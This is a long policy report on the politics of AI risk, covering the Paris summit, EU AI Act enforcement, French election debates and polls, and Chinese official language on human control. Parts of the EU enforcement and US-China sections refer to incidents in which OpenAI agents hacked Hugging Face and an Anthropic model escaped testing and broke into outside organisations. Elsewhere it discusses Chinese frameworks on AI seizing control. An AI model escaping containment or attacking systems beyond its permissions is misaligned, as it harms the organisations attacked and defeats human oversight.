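The AI Action Summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 was the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. France, which hosted it with India, dropped the word "safety" from the title and divided the programme into five themes: AI in the public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, and international governance. Safety was part of the trust theme.

This suited French official thinking. In March 2024 a government-appointed commission had advised against both excessive pessimism and excessive optimism about AI, and had focused mostly on investment plans. One of its members was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had called the idea that AI would take over the world "preposterously ridiculous". The hosts gained another reason to talk about investment in January 2025, when OpenAI and its partners announced a $500 billion plan for American data centres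 and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones at a much lower reported cost.

Macron replied with €109 billion of mostly private investment in France, which he called the equivalent of the American plan. The two plans were about equal relative to population, at roughly €1,600 per person in France and $1,500 in the United States. Von der Leyen announced that the EU would mobilise €200 billion. YouGov's *Where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence* quotes Macron as saying that Europe had to "resynchronise with the rest of the world", by which he meant simpler rules.

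J. D. Vance went further on his first foreign trip as American vice president. He said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He argued that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said his government would not accept the burden European rules already placed on American companies. He also said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would protect the public or the company. David Sacks accused Anthropic of this kind of regulatory capture that October.

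About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused, apparently for opposite reasons. The American government gave no formal explanation, but Vance's speech suggests that it disliked any commitment to international rules. The British government said the declaration was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Some British critics suspected that Keir Starmer refused only to stay on good terms with President Trump, which the prime minister's office denied.

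The summit dismayed many safety researchers. Bengio had led about 100 experts in writing an international report on AI's dangers for it, published less than two weeks beforehand. He complained that leaders had missed the chance to take the risks seriously. Dario Amodei also called the summit a missed opportunity. He expected AI systems comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, so losing a year mattered greatly to him.

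Those who welcomed the change had reasons besides profit. Many of the countries invited had no AI companies and were more worried about being left out of the technology than about losing control of it. Macron also thought Europe would have no say over AI if it only wrote rules for other people's models. A government with no AI industry does have little to bargain with, but this doesn't answer Bengio, because a country can build its own models and still lose control of them. More than 60 European companies backed the summit's new tone and wanted simpler rules.

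### Simpler and later rules

As the summit closed, the European Commission withdrew a proposed law that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, denied that American pressure was the reason. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act.

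The Commission gave them part of what they wanted in November 2025, when it proposed to postpone the rules on high-risk uses. The start date would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for most uses, and August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. The official reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

The proposal did not postpone the duties on models with systemic risk, so OpenAI would not get the extra time given to a company selling software that sorts job applications. The part of the Act closest to catastrophic risk probably survived the campaign against regulation partly because few European companies had a reason to fight it. The high-risk rules affect thousands of European businesses, many of them small, whereas the systemic-risk rules affect a few rich developers, most of them American, which had already accepted the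 code.

### The return of concern in 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict or withdraw them from the European market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI had disclosed the hacking of Hugging Face less than two weeks before the Commission gained these powers.

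Von der Leyen returned to the subject on 16 September, four days after Amodei's call for a slowdown. Several reports, including Stanciuc's *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (2026), presented her speech as support for slowing AI down. The European Commission's own summary, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), is more cautious. The Commission promises to bring the leading developers together to discuss how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", which would still leave the companies to set the pace. It also promises to work with friendly countries on evaluating models and giving early warning of danger.

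Europe would also lose less than America if frontier AI development slowed. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) noted that von der Leyen had called European AI essential to the continent's independence a year earlier, but now said Europe did not need to develop the most advanced technology to gain the most from it. If she believes this, she gives up little by asking others to slow down.

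Von der Leyen was still enthusiastic about AI. Rudl (2026), in *„Wir wollen Künstliche Intelligenz“*, a report for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, took the main message of the speech to be that AI should spread to every part of society. The Commission planned new measures to promote it in health, transport, farming, manufacturing and defence. In the opening pages of her *State of the Union 2026 Address* (von der Leyen, 2026), von der Leyen said European families were troubled first by the cost of living and housing, then by the effects of rapid technological change on jobs, society and democracy.

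### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. Virkkunen told a conference in Dublin in October that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The requests, first reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), concerned OpenAI's hack and a similar incident in which an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and broke into three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen also said that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

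On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission said publicly only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Both companies were testing when their models got out, so they have an obvious defence. However, the Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess the dangers that may stem from a model's "development", a word that would mean little if the exemption covered everything done before release.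 Stanciuc reports that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, and the Commission would presumably argue this.

Geography could matter too, because the duty concerns risks "at Union level". The Commission asked whether the agents had harmed any organisation based in the EU. Hugging Face has French founders and an office in Paris, but its headquarters are in New York.

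If the companies are reading the Act correctly, it has much the same gap as Britain's rules, but under the Commission's reading, the Commission already has a power that the Commons business committee wants British ministers to acquire. A court may eventually have to decide. The Commission will probably consider the US government's reaction carefully before it fines two American companies.

### French politics before the 2027 election

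France elects a new president in spring 2027, and Macron cannot stand for a third consecutive term. AI has become one of the main subjects of the campaign, according to Linternaute's *Suppression de fonctionnaires, budget géant, écologie…* (2026). Bruno Retailleau of the conservative Republicans devotes 56 pages of his programme to it, and two former centrist prime ministers, Édouard Philippe and Gabriel Attal, each devote a chapter. The other candidates, including Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the radical left, have so far offered occasional remarks or a few specific measures.

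On 4 December Retailleau, Philippe, Attal, the centre-left Raphaël Glucksmann and Marine Le Pen of the far-right National Rally debated AI on television for nearly two hours. Few countries have given the subject so much time in a national campaign. LCP's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), a summary by the parliamentary channel, focuses on the civil service, the funding of the welfare state and Europe. Retailleau said AI could free up almost 300,000 civil service posts. He would move half of them to front-line work and leave the other half unfilled as people retired. Le Pen wanted to make civil servants more productive without dismissing any. Glucksmann wanted AI and robots to help pay for welfare, and complained that opponents were using a new technology to pursue an old obsession with cutting public jobs.

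Loupia's *Quelle IA souveraine veulent les candidats à la présidentielle ?* (2026) reported that all five candidates wanted France to have "sovereign" AI but disagreed about taxing AI and about the EU's digital rules. Euronews' *What AI policy for France's next president?* (2026) likewise found agreement that France must prepare for economic and social upheaval. In these accounts, the danger is that France will lose jobs or become dependent on American technology.

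An earlier debate between the parties, held in Marseille in September, came closer to catastrophic risk. Olivier Faure, the Socialist leader, proposed treating AI as governments treat the climate, with an international scientific panel, regular summits to agree common rules, and an authority able to evaluate dangerous systems. Manuel Bompard of Mélenchon's party, France Unbowed, also wanted international regulation, and criticised France for staying out of a United Nations working group on AI. Further to the right, Sarah Knafo of Reconquest saw AI as a chance to eliminate 800,000 civil service jobs. *IA : le débat ne fait que commencer*, published in the left-wing magazine Regards, summed up the divide as one between regulating more and leaving entrepreneurs to work. It also noted that every party used the word "sovereignty", although some meant attracting American companies to France and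 others meant doing without them.

Faure's idea is close to von der Leyen's 2023 proposal, but an authority that evaluates AI could work entirely on products such as hospital software and never address catastrophic risk. France therefore resembles Ohio in the American midterms, where AI was a prominent issue but catastrophic risk was not.

### What French voters think

French voters are about as worried as Americans. The poll that Public First conducted for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026 also covered France and four other countries (Loupia 2026, *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité*). The detailed French results below come from *IA avancée : 62,3 % des Français voient un risque existentiel* (Levy 2026).

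| Answer | France (2,094 adults) | United States (2,064 adults) |
|---|---|---|
| AI destroying humanity is almost certain | 12.2% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 23.5% | 20% |
| Moderate risk | 26.6% | 26% |
| At least a moderate risk | 62.3% | 63% |
| Companies should pause development | 48.3% | 48% |
| Development should continue for its benefits | 33.4% | 31% |

Americans were five percentage points more likely than the French to choose the most extreme answer, a larger gap than chance would normally produce in samples of this size. Their answers were otherwise similar, even though French voters, unlike Americans, had not spent the autumn seeing advertisements about AI. Germans and Spaniards were clearly less worried.

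Support for a pause also varied less by party in France than in the United States. It was 55.8% among people who had voted for the left-wing alliance, 50.6% among those who had voted for Macron's centrists and 48.4% among those who had voted for the National Rally, so a presidential candidate who proposed a pause would have potential supporters in all three groups. The gap of about seven points was half the gap between Harris and Trump voters in the same poll.

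Agreement was lower when the question asked about letting France fall behind for the sake of safer AI, which 42.6% would accept and 40.2% would not. Men were much more likely to refuse (50.3%) than women (31%). In Britain and Canada, about 53% would accept falling behind. The candidates' talk of sovereignty may explain some of this difference, but the poll cannot show whether voters were following politicians or the reverse.

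Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American group that favours rapid innovation, told reporters that the results looked like an ordinary technology panic, in which people fear a technology before they have much experience of it. Spain fits this theory, since its people used AI the most of the six countries and were among the least worried. Germany does not, because at least a third of Germans rarely or never used AI and they were also comparatively calm. Young French adults fit it least. Only 4.8% of those aged 18 to 24 never used AI, compared with 22% of all adults, yet 55.3% of this age group wanted a pause, the highest share of any.

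### Opinion across the EU

Most polls of Europeans cover regulation in general, not catastrophe. A question in the 2026 Special Eurobarometer, the European Commission's own survey, measured only support for a policy. In response, 80% of EU citizens agreed that governments should carefully regulate AI "to ensure safety", even if developers faced some constraints (The Brussels Times, *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*). Only 15% wanted as few restrictions as possible.

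In autumn 2025, YouGov asked people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain whether it was more important to regulate AI effectively or to encourage its development. Majorities in all seven countries, ranging from 55% to 73%, chose regulation, the opposite of the priorities European leaders had adopted in Paris.

IE University's *European Tech Insights* (2025), a survey of 3,010 adults in ten European countries that October, also found that voters' priorities differed from their leaders'. Asked what Europe's main goal in technology should be, 42% chose safety and resilience, 36% inclusion and 22% competitiveness. About 71% would rather spend public money on things like education and health care than on keeping up in AI. The first question made people prioritize, but only among goals for technology, and "safety and resilience" could also mean protection from hackers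 or from a cut in the supply of chips. The second result is better evidence of salience because people had to weigh AI against other areas of public spending.

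## China

Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, and pollsters in China cannot freely ask people whether they trust the government to control AI. Observers therefore cannot measure the salience of catastrophic AI risk there as they can in France or the United States. They have to infer elite opinion from what leaders, committees and scientists publish.

Lower officials repeat the wording of speeches by Xi Jinping, who leads both the Communist Party and the state. When a phrase about AI turns up in one ministry after another, the leadership has clearly approved it, but the officials using it may not believe it. Party documents are better evidence of priorities, because departments compete to get their subjects into them and have to act on the result. These documents are usually too brief to show which danger the drafters had in mind. Technical standards are much more detailed and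 can become requirements for companies, but specialists write them, and the Politburo, the party's two dozen top leaders, may know little about their contents.

Scientists have some freedom to warn about AI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, has signed several international statements about losing control of AI. In June 2024 Xi sent Yao a letter praising his work, so a scientist can evidently give such warnings and keep the leader's favour, though this doesn't mean Xi agrees with them. Scientists who think government policy is reckless would have good reason to keep quiet, so it is hard to know how typical Yao is. Expert commentary on official texts can explain the intent behind them, especially when it appears on a government website, but commentators may also be promoting the reading they prefer.

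### Official language from 2023 to 2025

In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum for countries in China's Belt and Road investment programme. The initiative calls on developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, an obvious reference to American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Chinese statements have paired these two ideas ever since.

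The party addressed AI safety in its domestic plans in July 2024, at the Third Plenum, a Central Committee meeting that set economic policy for the next several years. The plenum's decision called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. This was only one clause in a long document, but the drafters put it in a passage on public safety, alongside food, medicines, biological hazards and cybersecurity. A study guide for officials then warned against unrestrained growth at the expense of safety.

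These texts are harder to interpret in translation because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. In English, "AI safety" usually refers to preventing accidents, including AI escaping human control, while "AI security" refers to protection against attacks by hostile people. The official translation of the plenum's decision uses "safety", but a Chinese official reading the original might think first of hackers or state secrets.

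The word *kekong*, "controllable", is ambiguous in a different way, and in a Chinese document it does not necessarily refer to the risk of losing control of AI. In April 2025 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI, where the leaders hear from an expert and Xi gives instructions. He said that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, asked for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and wanted AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". But the official summary also called for "independent and controllable" hardware and software, meaning technology that foreign governments cannot cut off. Most of the summary was about developing AI.

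The technical documents are less ambiguous. In September 2024 TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, published the first AI Safety Governance Framework, which DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) describes as a way to implement Xi's initiative. This version already listed, as one of several ethical risks, that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people.

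The second version gave the danger more prominence. It came out on 15 September 2025 at the main forum of a national cybersecurity week, according to the official announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that a new appendix begins with human control and calls for systems that leave people the "final decision-making authority" at critical stages. For extreme situations, the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control", which would let an operator stop a system at once. It also warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommends keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data.

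According to China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called it a "major leap" that the core aim was now to keep AI under human control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote, in Sheehan and Singer's translation, that the framework had brought "existential risks" into policy. His examples were people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI behaving uncontrollably, so he seems to have meant catastrophe in general, not only extinction.

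| Date | Text | What it says about control | Legal duty for AI developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | AI should always remain under human control | No |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | The state should oversee AI safety (or security) | No |
| September 2024 | First safety framework | AI might try to seize control in future | No |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | AI should be safe, reliable and controllable | No |
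| September 2025 | Second safety framework | People should have the final decision and a way to stop AI | No |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | AI should always be under human control | No |

Xi's wording hardly changed in nearly three years. The specialists' documents changed more, which suggests that the specialists did most of the thinking about how people might lose control of AI.

None of these texts binds AI companies, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. TC260 published a draft plan for the necessary standards four months after the first framework. Ten days after the second framework, it asked organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. But the first standards to take effect covered the labelling of AI-generated content, which is much easier to specify than control over a very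 capable system.

### The Shanghai speech and the reply to Amodei

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, a few days before OpenAI disclosed the hacking of Hugging Face. In the official English text of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he asked how people should get along with "thinking machines". He then called for laws, and for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He had asked the Politburo for the same three systems in April 2025.

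Safety was the second of Xi's four main points; the others were economic development, cultural diversity and international cooperation. Immediately after the sentence on human control, he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a common Chinese complaint about American export controls. He announced that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier, had been set up in Shanghai, and promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years.

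Two months later, Beijing responded coldly to Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. Amodei thought that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but he also wrote that China taking the lead would be a "grave danger" to America and other countries (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them. He also wanted to stop smuggling and prevent Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

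On 14 September a Reuters journalist asked the Foreign Ministry about calls by Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk to slow down, and about Amodei's view that a Chinese advantage would endanger the United States. In the official transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (China's Foreign Ministry, 2026), Guo called AI consequential for all humanity, asked everyone to promote its "open and inclusive development", and said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts towards sound global governance.

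Guo's term "fear-mongering" could mean that Beijing thinks the dangers of AI are imaginary, but it is at least as likely to refer to fear of China. The journalist had mentioned both that fear and calls to slow AI down, and Guo did not say which fear he meant. He neither accepted nor explicitly rejected a slowdown. In the Associated Press's own translation, he says that fearmongering would "disrupt the process" of global AI governance, which sounds a little more like an accusation of sabotage but is just as ambiguous.

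Beijing could support human control of AI, and even be very frightened of the technology, and still reject Amodei's plan. Amodei would slow AI development only as much as the democracies' lead over China allows, so export controls that lengthen the lead would give American companies more time for safety research. Chinese leaders would be accepting permanent second place to make the American companies' work safer.

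Chinese officials also tend to talk about building control while AI advances. In Shanghai, Xi compared AI to a "fine steed" that should gallop "with both speed and stability". Amodei argues that AI is already moving too fast for the people trying to control it. The weekend Amodei published his essay, Xi proposed a shared community for open-source AI at a New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of emerging economies. China's AI diplomacy depends on offering other countries cheap and capable models, which a slowdown would make harder.

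The unfair terms are only part of the explanation, however. China has not proposed a slowdown on its own terms, such as equal limits on both countries, verified by inspectors. Its enthusiasm for open models is also hard to reconcile with its language on control. The second framework warns that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models", but offers little remedy beyond better assessment. A government that put control first would probably hesitate to encourage dozens of countries to copy models that nobody can withdraw.

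### Real concern, party control or diplomacy

There is decent evidence that some influential people in China are worried about AI itself. Alibaba, Huawei, leading laboratories and the technical bodies closest to the government contributed to the second framework. Sheehan and Singer conclude that its main audience was domestic, because the regulator released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations General Assembly the following week. The first version had already led to Chinese standards. The detailed instructions for domestic engineers about emergency switches also suggest that the purpose was not only to impress foreigners.

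A second view is that the leaders mainly fear for political stability. China's binding rules on AI support this view, because their main purpose has been to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs secondary. A company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public must keep it from undermining the party, but no rule requires proof that the model cannot escape the company's control. The head of the Ministry of State Security, whose job includes protecting the party's rule, has also called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI "security risks" (Castillo and Chan's translation).

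Fear for the party's power and fear of catastrophe overlap, though. As Sheehan and Singer point out, an AI system that escaped human control would also escape the party's control. The party has spent decades preventing rival centres of power, so it has a strong reason to worry about such a system. The two motives would lead to different policies mainly when a danger does not threaten the party. For example, a leadership concerned only with its own rule would filter chatbots' answers carefully but might tolerate a model that helped criminals attack other countries.

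Most of the evidence for diplomatic positioning is in the speeches. Xi usually mentions human control when he addresses foreign audiences, and in the same speeches he complains about American restrictions and makes an offer to poorer countries. The TC260 committee published both frameworks in English as well as Chinese, and the second states that the first was meant to promote consensus among governments. China gives up little to gain a reputation for responsibility while the American president calls AI regulation a globalist scheme. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that analysts thought Xi's three meetings with Donald Trump that year had improved Xi's standing in the world, while Trump had gained little.

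The three motives are compatible. In his commentary on the second framework, Wang wrote that it protected national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Chinese specialists are probably sincerely concerned, and the leaders have probably let them write this concern into official guidance because it also suits the party's interest in control and its foreign policy. Nobody outside Xi's circle can know how worried he is.

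It is easier to judge how much priority China gives to AI risk than whether its concern is sincere. Sheehan and Singer thought in late 2025 that China gave more weight to developing AI than to its risks "in both rhetoric and practice". Xi's 2026 speech, in which one of four points was about safety, suggests that development still comes first. A decision to give up some AI progress for safety, such as holding back a strong Chinese model because it had failed a test for loss of control, would be good evidence that this had changed.

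### The Chinese public and AI researchers

Surveys consistently find the Chinese public among the world's most optimistic about AI. In 2019 Gallup, working for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, asked people in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. In China, 59% said it would mostly help and 9% said it would mostly harm. In a 2024 survey by Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought products that use AI had more benefits than drawbacks.

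Ipsos recruits its participants online and acknowledges that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and wealthy than the general population. Such people have gained a great deal from technology. The sample underrepresents elderly farmers, as well as factory workers in smaller towns, who may worry more about robots replacing them. Gallup's sample was broader, but its interviews took place more than three years before ChatGPT's release, so they are weak evidence of opinion about current models.

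Fear of the authorities could also distort the answers. In surveys by the political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, more than 90% of Chinese respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly. Support fell to between 50% and 70% when the researchers used a method that hid each person's answer. A question about AI products is much less dangerous to answer than one about the party, so the distortion should be smaller. But the government promotes AI as a national project, and some people may prefer not to criticise AI to a stranger.

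Optimism about AI products does not rule out fear of catastrophe either. Someone may enjoy a translation app and still think machines could escape control in 30 years. Neither of these surveys asked about extinction or made people choose between AI and other political issues, so they cannot show whether the risk is salient to Chinese citizens.

There is less evidence about Chinese AI researchers, and some of it is old. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task. The median forecast was 28 years among those who had taken their first degree in China and 76 years among those who had taken it in the United States. This makes it unlikely that Chinese researchers dismiss the danger because they think very capable AI is far away. It doesn't show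 that the researchers educated in China were worried, and many of them were probably working in America.

In April 2023, Zeng Yi's Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing surveyed 566 people in China, including researchers, engineers and students, about the open letter calling for a six-month pause. Just over a quarter supported pausing work on models more powerful than GPT-4, but more than nine in ten wanted an ethics and safety framework for every large model. The respondents chose to take part in an online survey by an institute known for its interest in AI risk, so they were probably more concerned about it than their colleagues. Most still wanted rules without a pause, which the Chinese government later proposed.

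### AI risk in talks with Washington

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, after Presidents Xi and Biden agreed to them the previous November. The American side raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions.

Biden and Xi made more progress when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment in 2022, so the main development was China's agreement. Neither leader had to concede much, since hardly anyone wants AI to make that decision. The understanding was narrow and included no inspections. It also would not prevent AI from misleading the officers who advise a president about an incoming attack.

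AI returned to the agenda in September 2026, when American and Chinese negotiators discussed it during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later, Xi told Trump at the White House that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, as Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026) reported. The governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

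The American and Chinese governments gave their AI talks different names. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government wrote "AI Dialogue". The White House nevertheless said that both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had started using "super intelligence" for the technology as a whole, so the American name does not mean that the governments have begun negotiating about AI that exceeds the best humans. His claim that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" was probably about AI in general too.

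The incident channel could be useful in a case like the Hugging Face hack. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would need to know quickly whether Washington had ordered the attack or a company had lost control of its model. A wrong answer could start a conflict. But the channel would not make an accident less likely, because it limits neither country's models. Analysts told CBS News that the summit had produced no major breakthrough, but that the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) noted that technology competition remained unresolved.

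US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in November that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The treasury secretary's involvement suggests that AI risk was still tied to the trade negotiations, where either government might use it as a bargaining chip.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has a single sentence on AI, in which Xi asked the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not mention a reply from Trump. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

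BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a more substantial result, but Xinhua mentioned no such agreement. The report is doubtful because China had been asking for cooperation on safety for three years and would have had good reason to publicise an agreement. BigGo Finance also wrote that Trump and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

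Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the truce. The restrictions make a deal on AI risk harder to reach, because Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back. But removing them would also increase the risk, since Chinese companies could then train stronger models sooner, and neither government has yet found a way to check how the other controls its models.

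## Canada, India, Australia and surveys across countries

South Koreans and Indians, like people in China, seem fairly relaxed about AI. When the Pew Research Center polled 25 countries in the first half of 2025, 16% of South Koreans and 19% of Indians were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The median for the 25 countries was 34%, according to Pew's *Concern and excitement about AI*, and in 15 of them the largest group was equally concerned and excited. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reported that only Italians matched the American figure of about 50%.

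In May and June 2023, the polling firm Ipsos asked roughly 22,800 adults in 31 countries whether products and services that use AI made them nervous. Australians were the most nervous and the Japanese the least. Between November 2024 and January 2025, the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that people in emerging economies trusted AI more than people in advanced ones. In Australia, 30% thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, the lowest share of any country surveyed.

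None of these questions mentions extinction or loss of control. In a September 2026 poll for Politico, Public First did ask whether AI could destroy humanity, but only in six wealthy countries, so the results cannot show whether Indians or Brazilians fear catastrophe less than Americans do.

| Survey | Date | Countries | What it measured | Spread | About catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | May–June 2023 | 31 | AI products make me nervous | Australia 69%, Japan 23% | No |
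| KPMG and Melbourne | November 2024 – January 2025 | 47 | Willing to trust AI | Advanced economies 39%, emerging economies 57% | No |
| Pew Research Center | January–June 2025 | 25 | More concerned than excited | United States and Italy about 50%, South Korea 16% | No |
| Public First for Politico | September 2026 | 6 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | United States 63%, France 62%, lower in Germany and Spain | Yes |

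In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI published since 2011. They were surprised to find almost nothing on artificial general intelligence, and only about a tenth of the studies compared countries.

GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that just over a third of more than 18,000 people polled in 15 countries ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. The pollster, Public First, is unrelated to the American campaign group Public First Action. The share is far higher than the 6% of American voters who put AI among their top two issues that same month, but respondents to the international poll could evidently name several concerns, and "AI development" could also mean job losses.

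### Safety or innovation

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and picked the one they preferred, which made them choose between goals that most polls let people support together. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because the researchers varied these features independently, they could work out how much each one affected people's choices.

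Safety had the largest effect on people's choices. In two-way choices, people picked proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. The other two features had only about a quarter as much effect. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small in China to rule out chance.

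Even this experiment used proposals about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare rather than catastrophe. The warfare questions touched on human control, but respondents did not have to say whether humanity might lose control altogether.

### Why some publics worry more than others

KPMG's figures suggest that people in richer countries are more worried, possibly because people in fast-growing economies expect more from new technology. But in Pew's survey, the public in South Korea, a rich country, was the least worried, while about half of people in Brazil, a much poorer one, were more concerned than excited. Part of the gap in KPMG's figures may also come from how it recruited people, because online samples in poorer countries tend to overrepresent educated city dwellers, as they do in China.

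Trust in government fits some of the results better. Pew also asked whether people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In India 89% did, compared with 22% in Greece, where about half the public was mainly concerned about AI. But the causation could run either way, because people who are calm about AI have less reason to doubt their government's handling of it. Lundgren and Tallberg found no association between a person's trust in government and support for AI regulation, so people who trust their government may be less anxious about AI but just as likely to want it regulated.

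People with more exposure to AI tend to worry about it less than others in their country, but countries with more exposure tend to be more worried. In many countries, people who are online almost constantly are less worried than those online less often. In Greece, 20% of them were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of people online less often. In South Korea, 39% of people who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Yet only about one in seven Indians had heard a lot about AI, compared with nearly half of Americans, and Indians were much less worried. Age may largely explain the Greek result, since 59% of Greeks aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with only 18% of those under 35.

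Media coverage is the explanation with the least evidence for or against it. Ipsos found that people were most nervous about AI in English-speaking countries, which share a lot of news and many films about machines that kill people. But Italians were as worried as Americans in Pew's survey, which shared English-language media would not explain. A proper test would compare the number of stories about AI's dangers in each country with the results of repeated polls.

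Lundgren and Tallberg found that people's beliefs about AI itself were a better predictor of their preference for safety. Respondents who thought AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly, whatever their politics. This finding is almost circular, since worrying about AI and preferring safety are such similar attitudes. Still, it led the researchers to compare AI with nuclear energy, where a prominent accident can change opinion quickly.

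### The Global Risks Perception Survey

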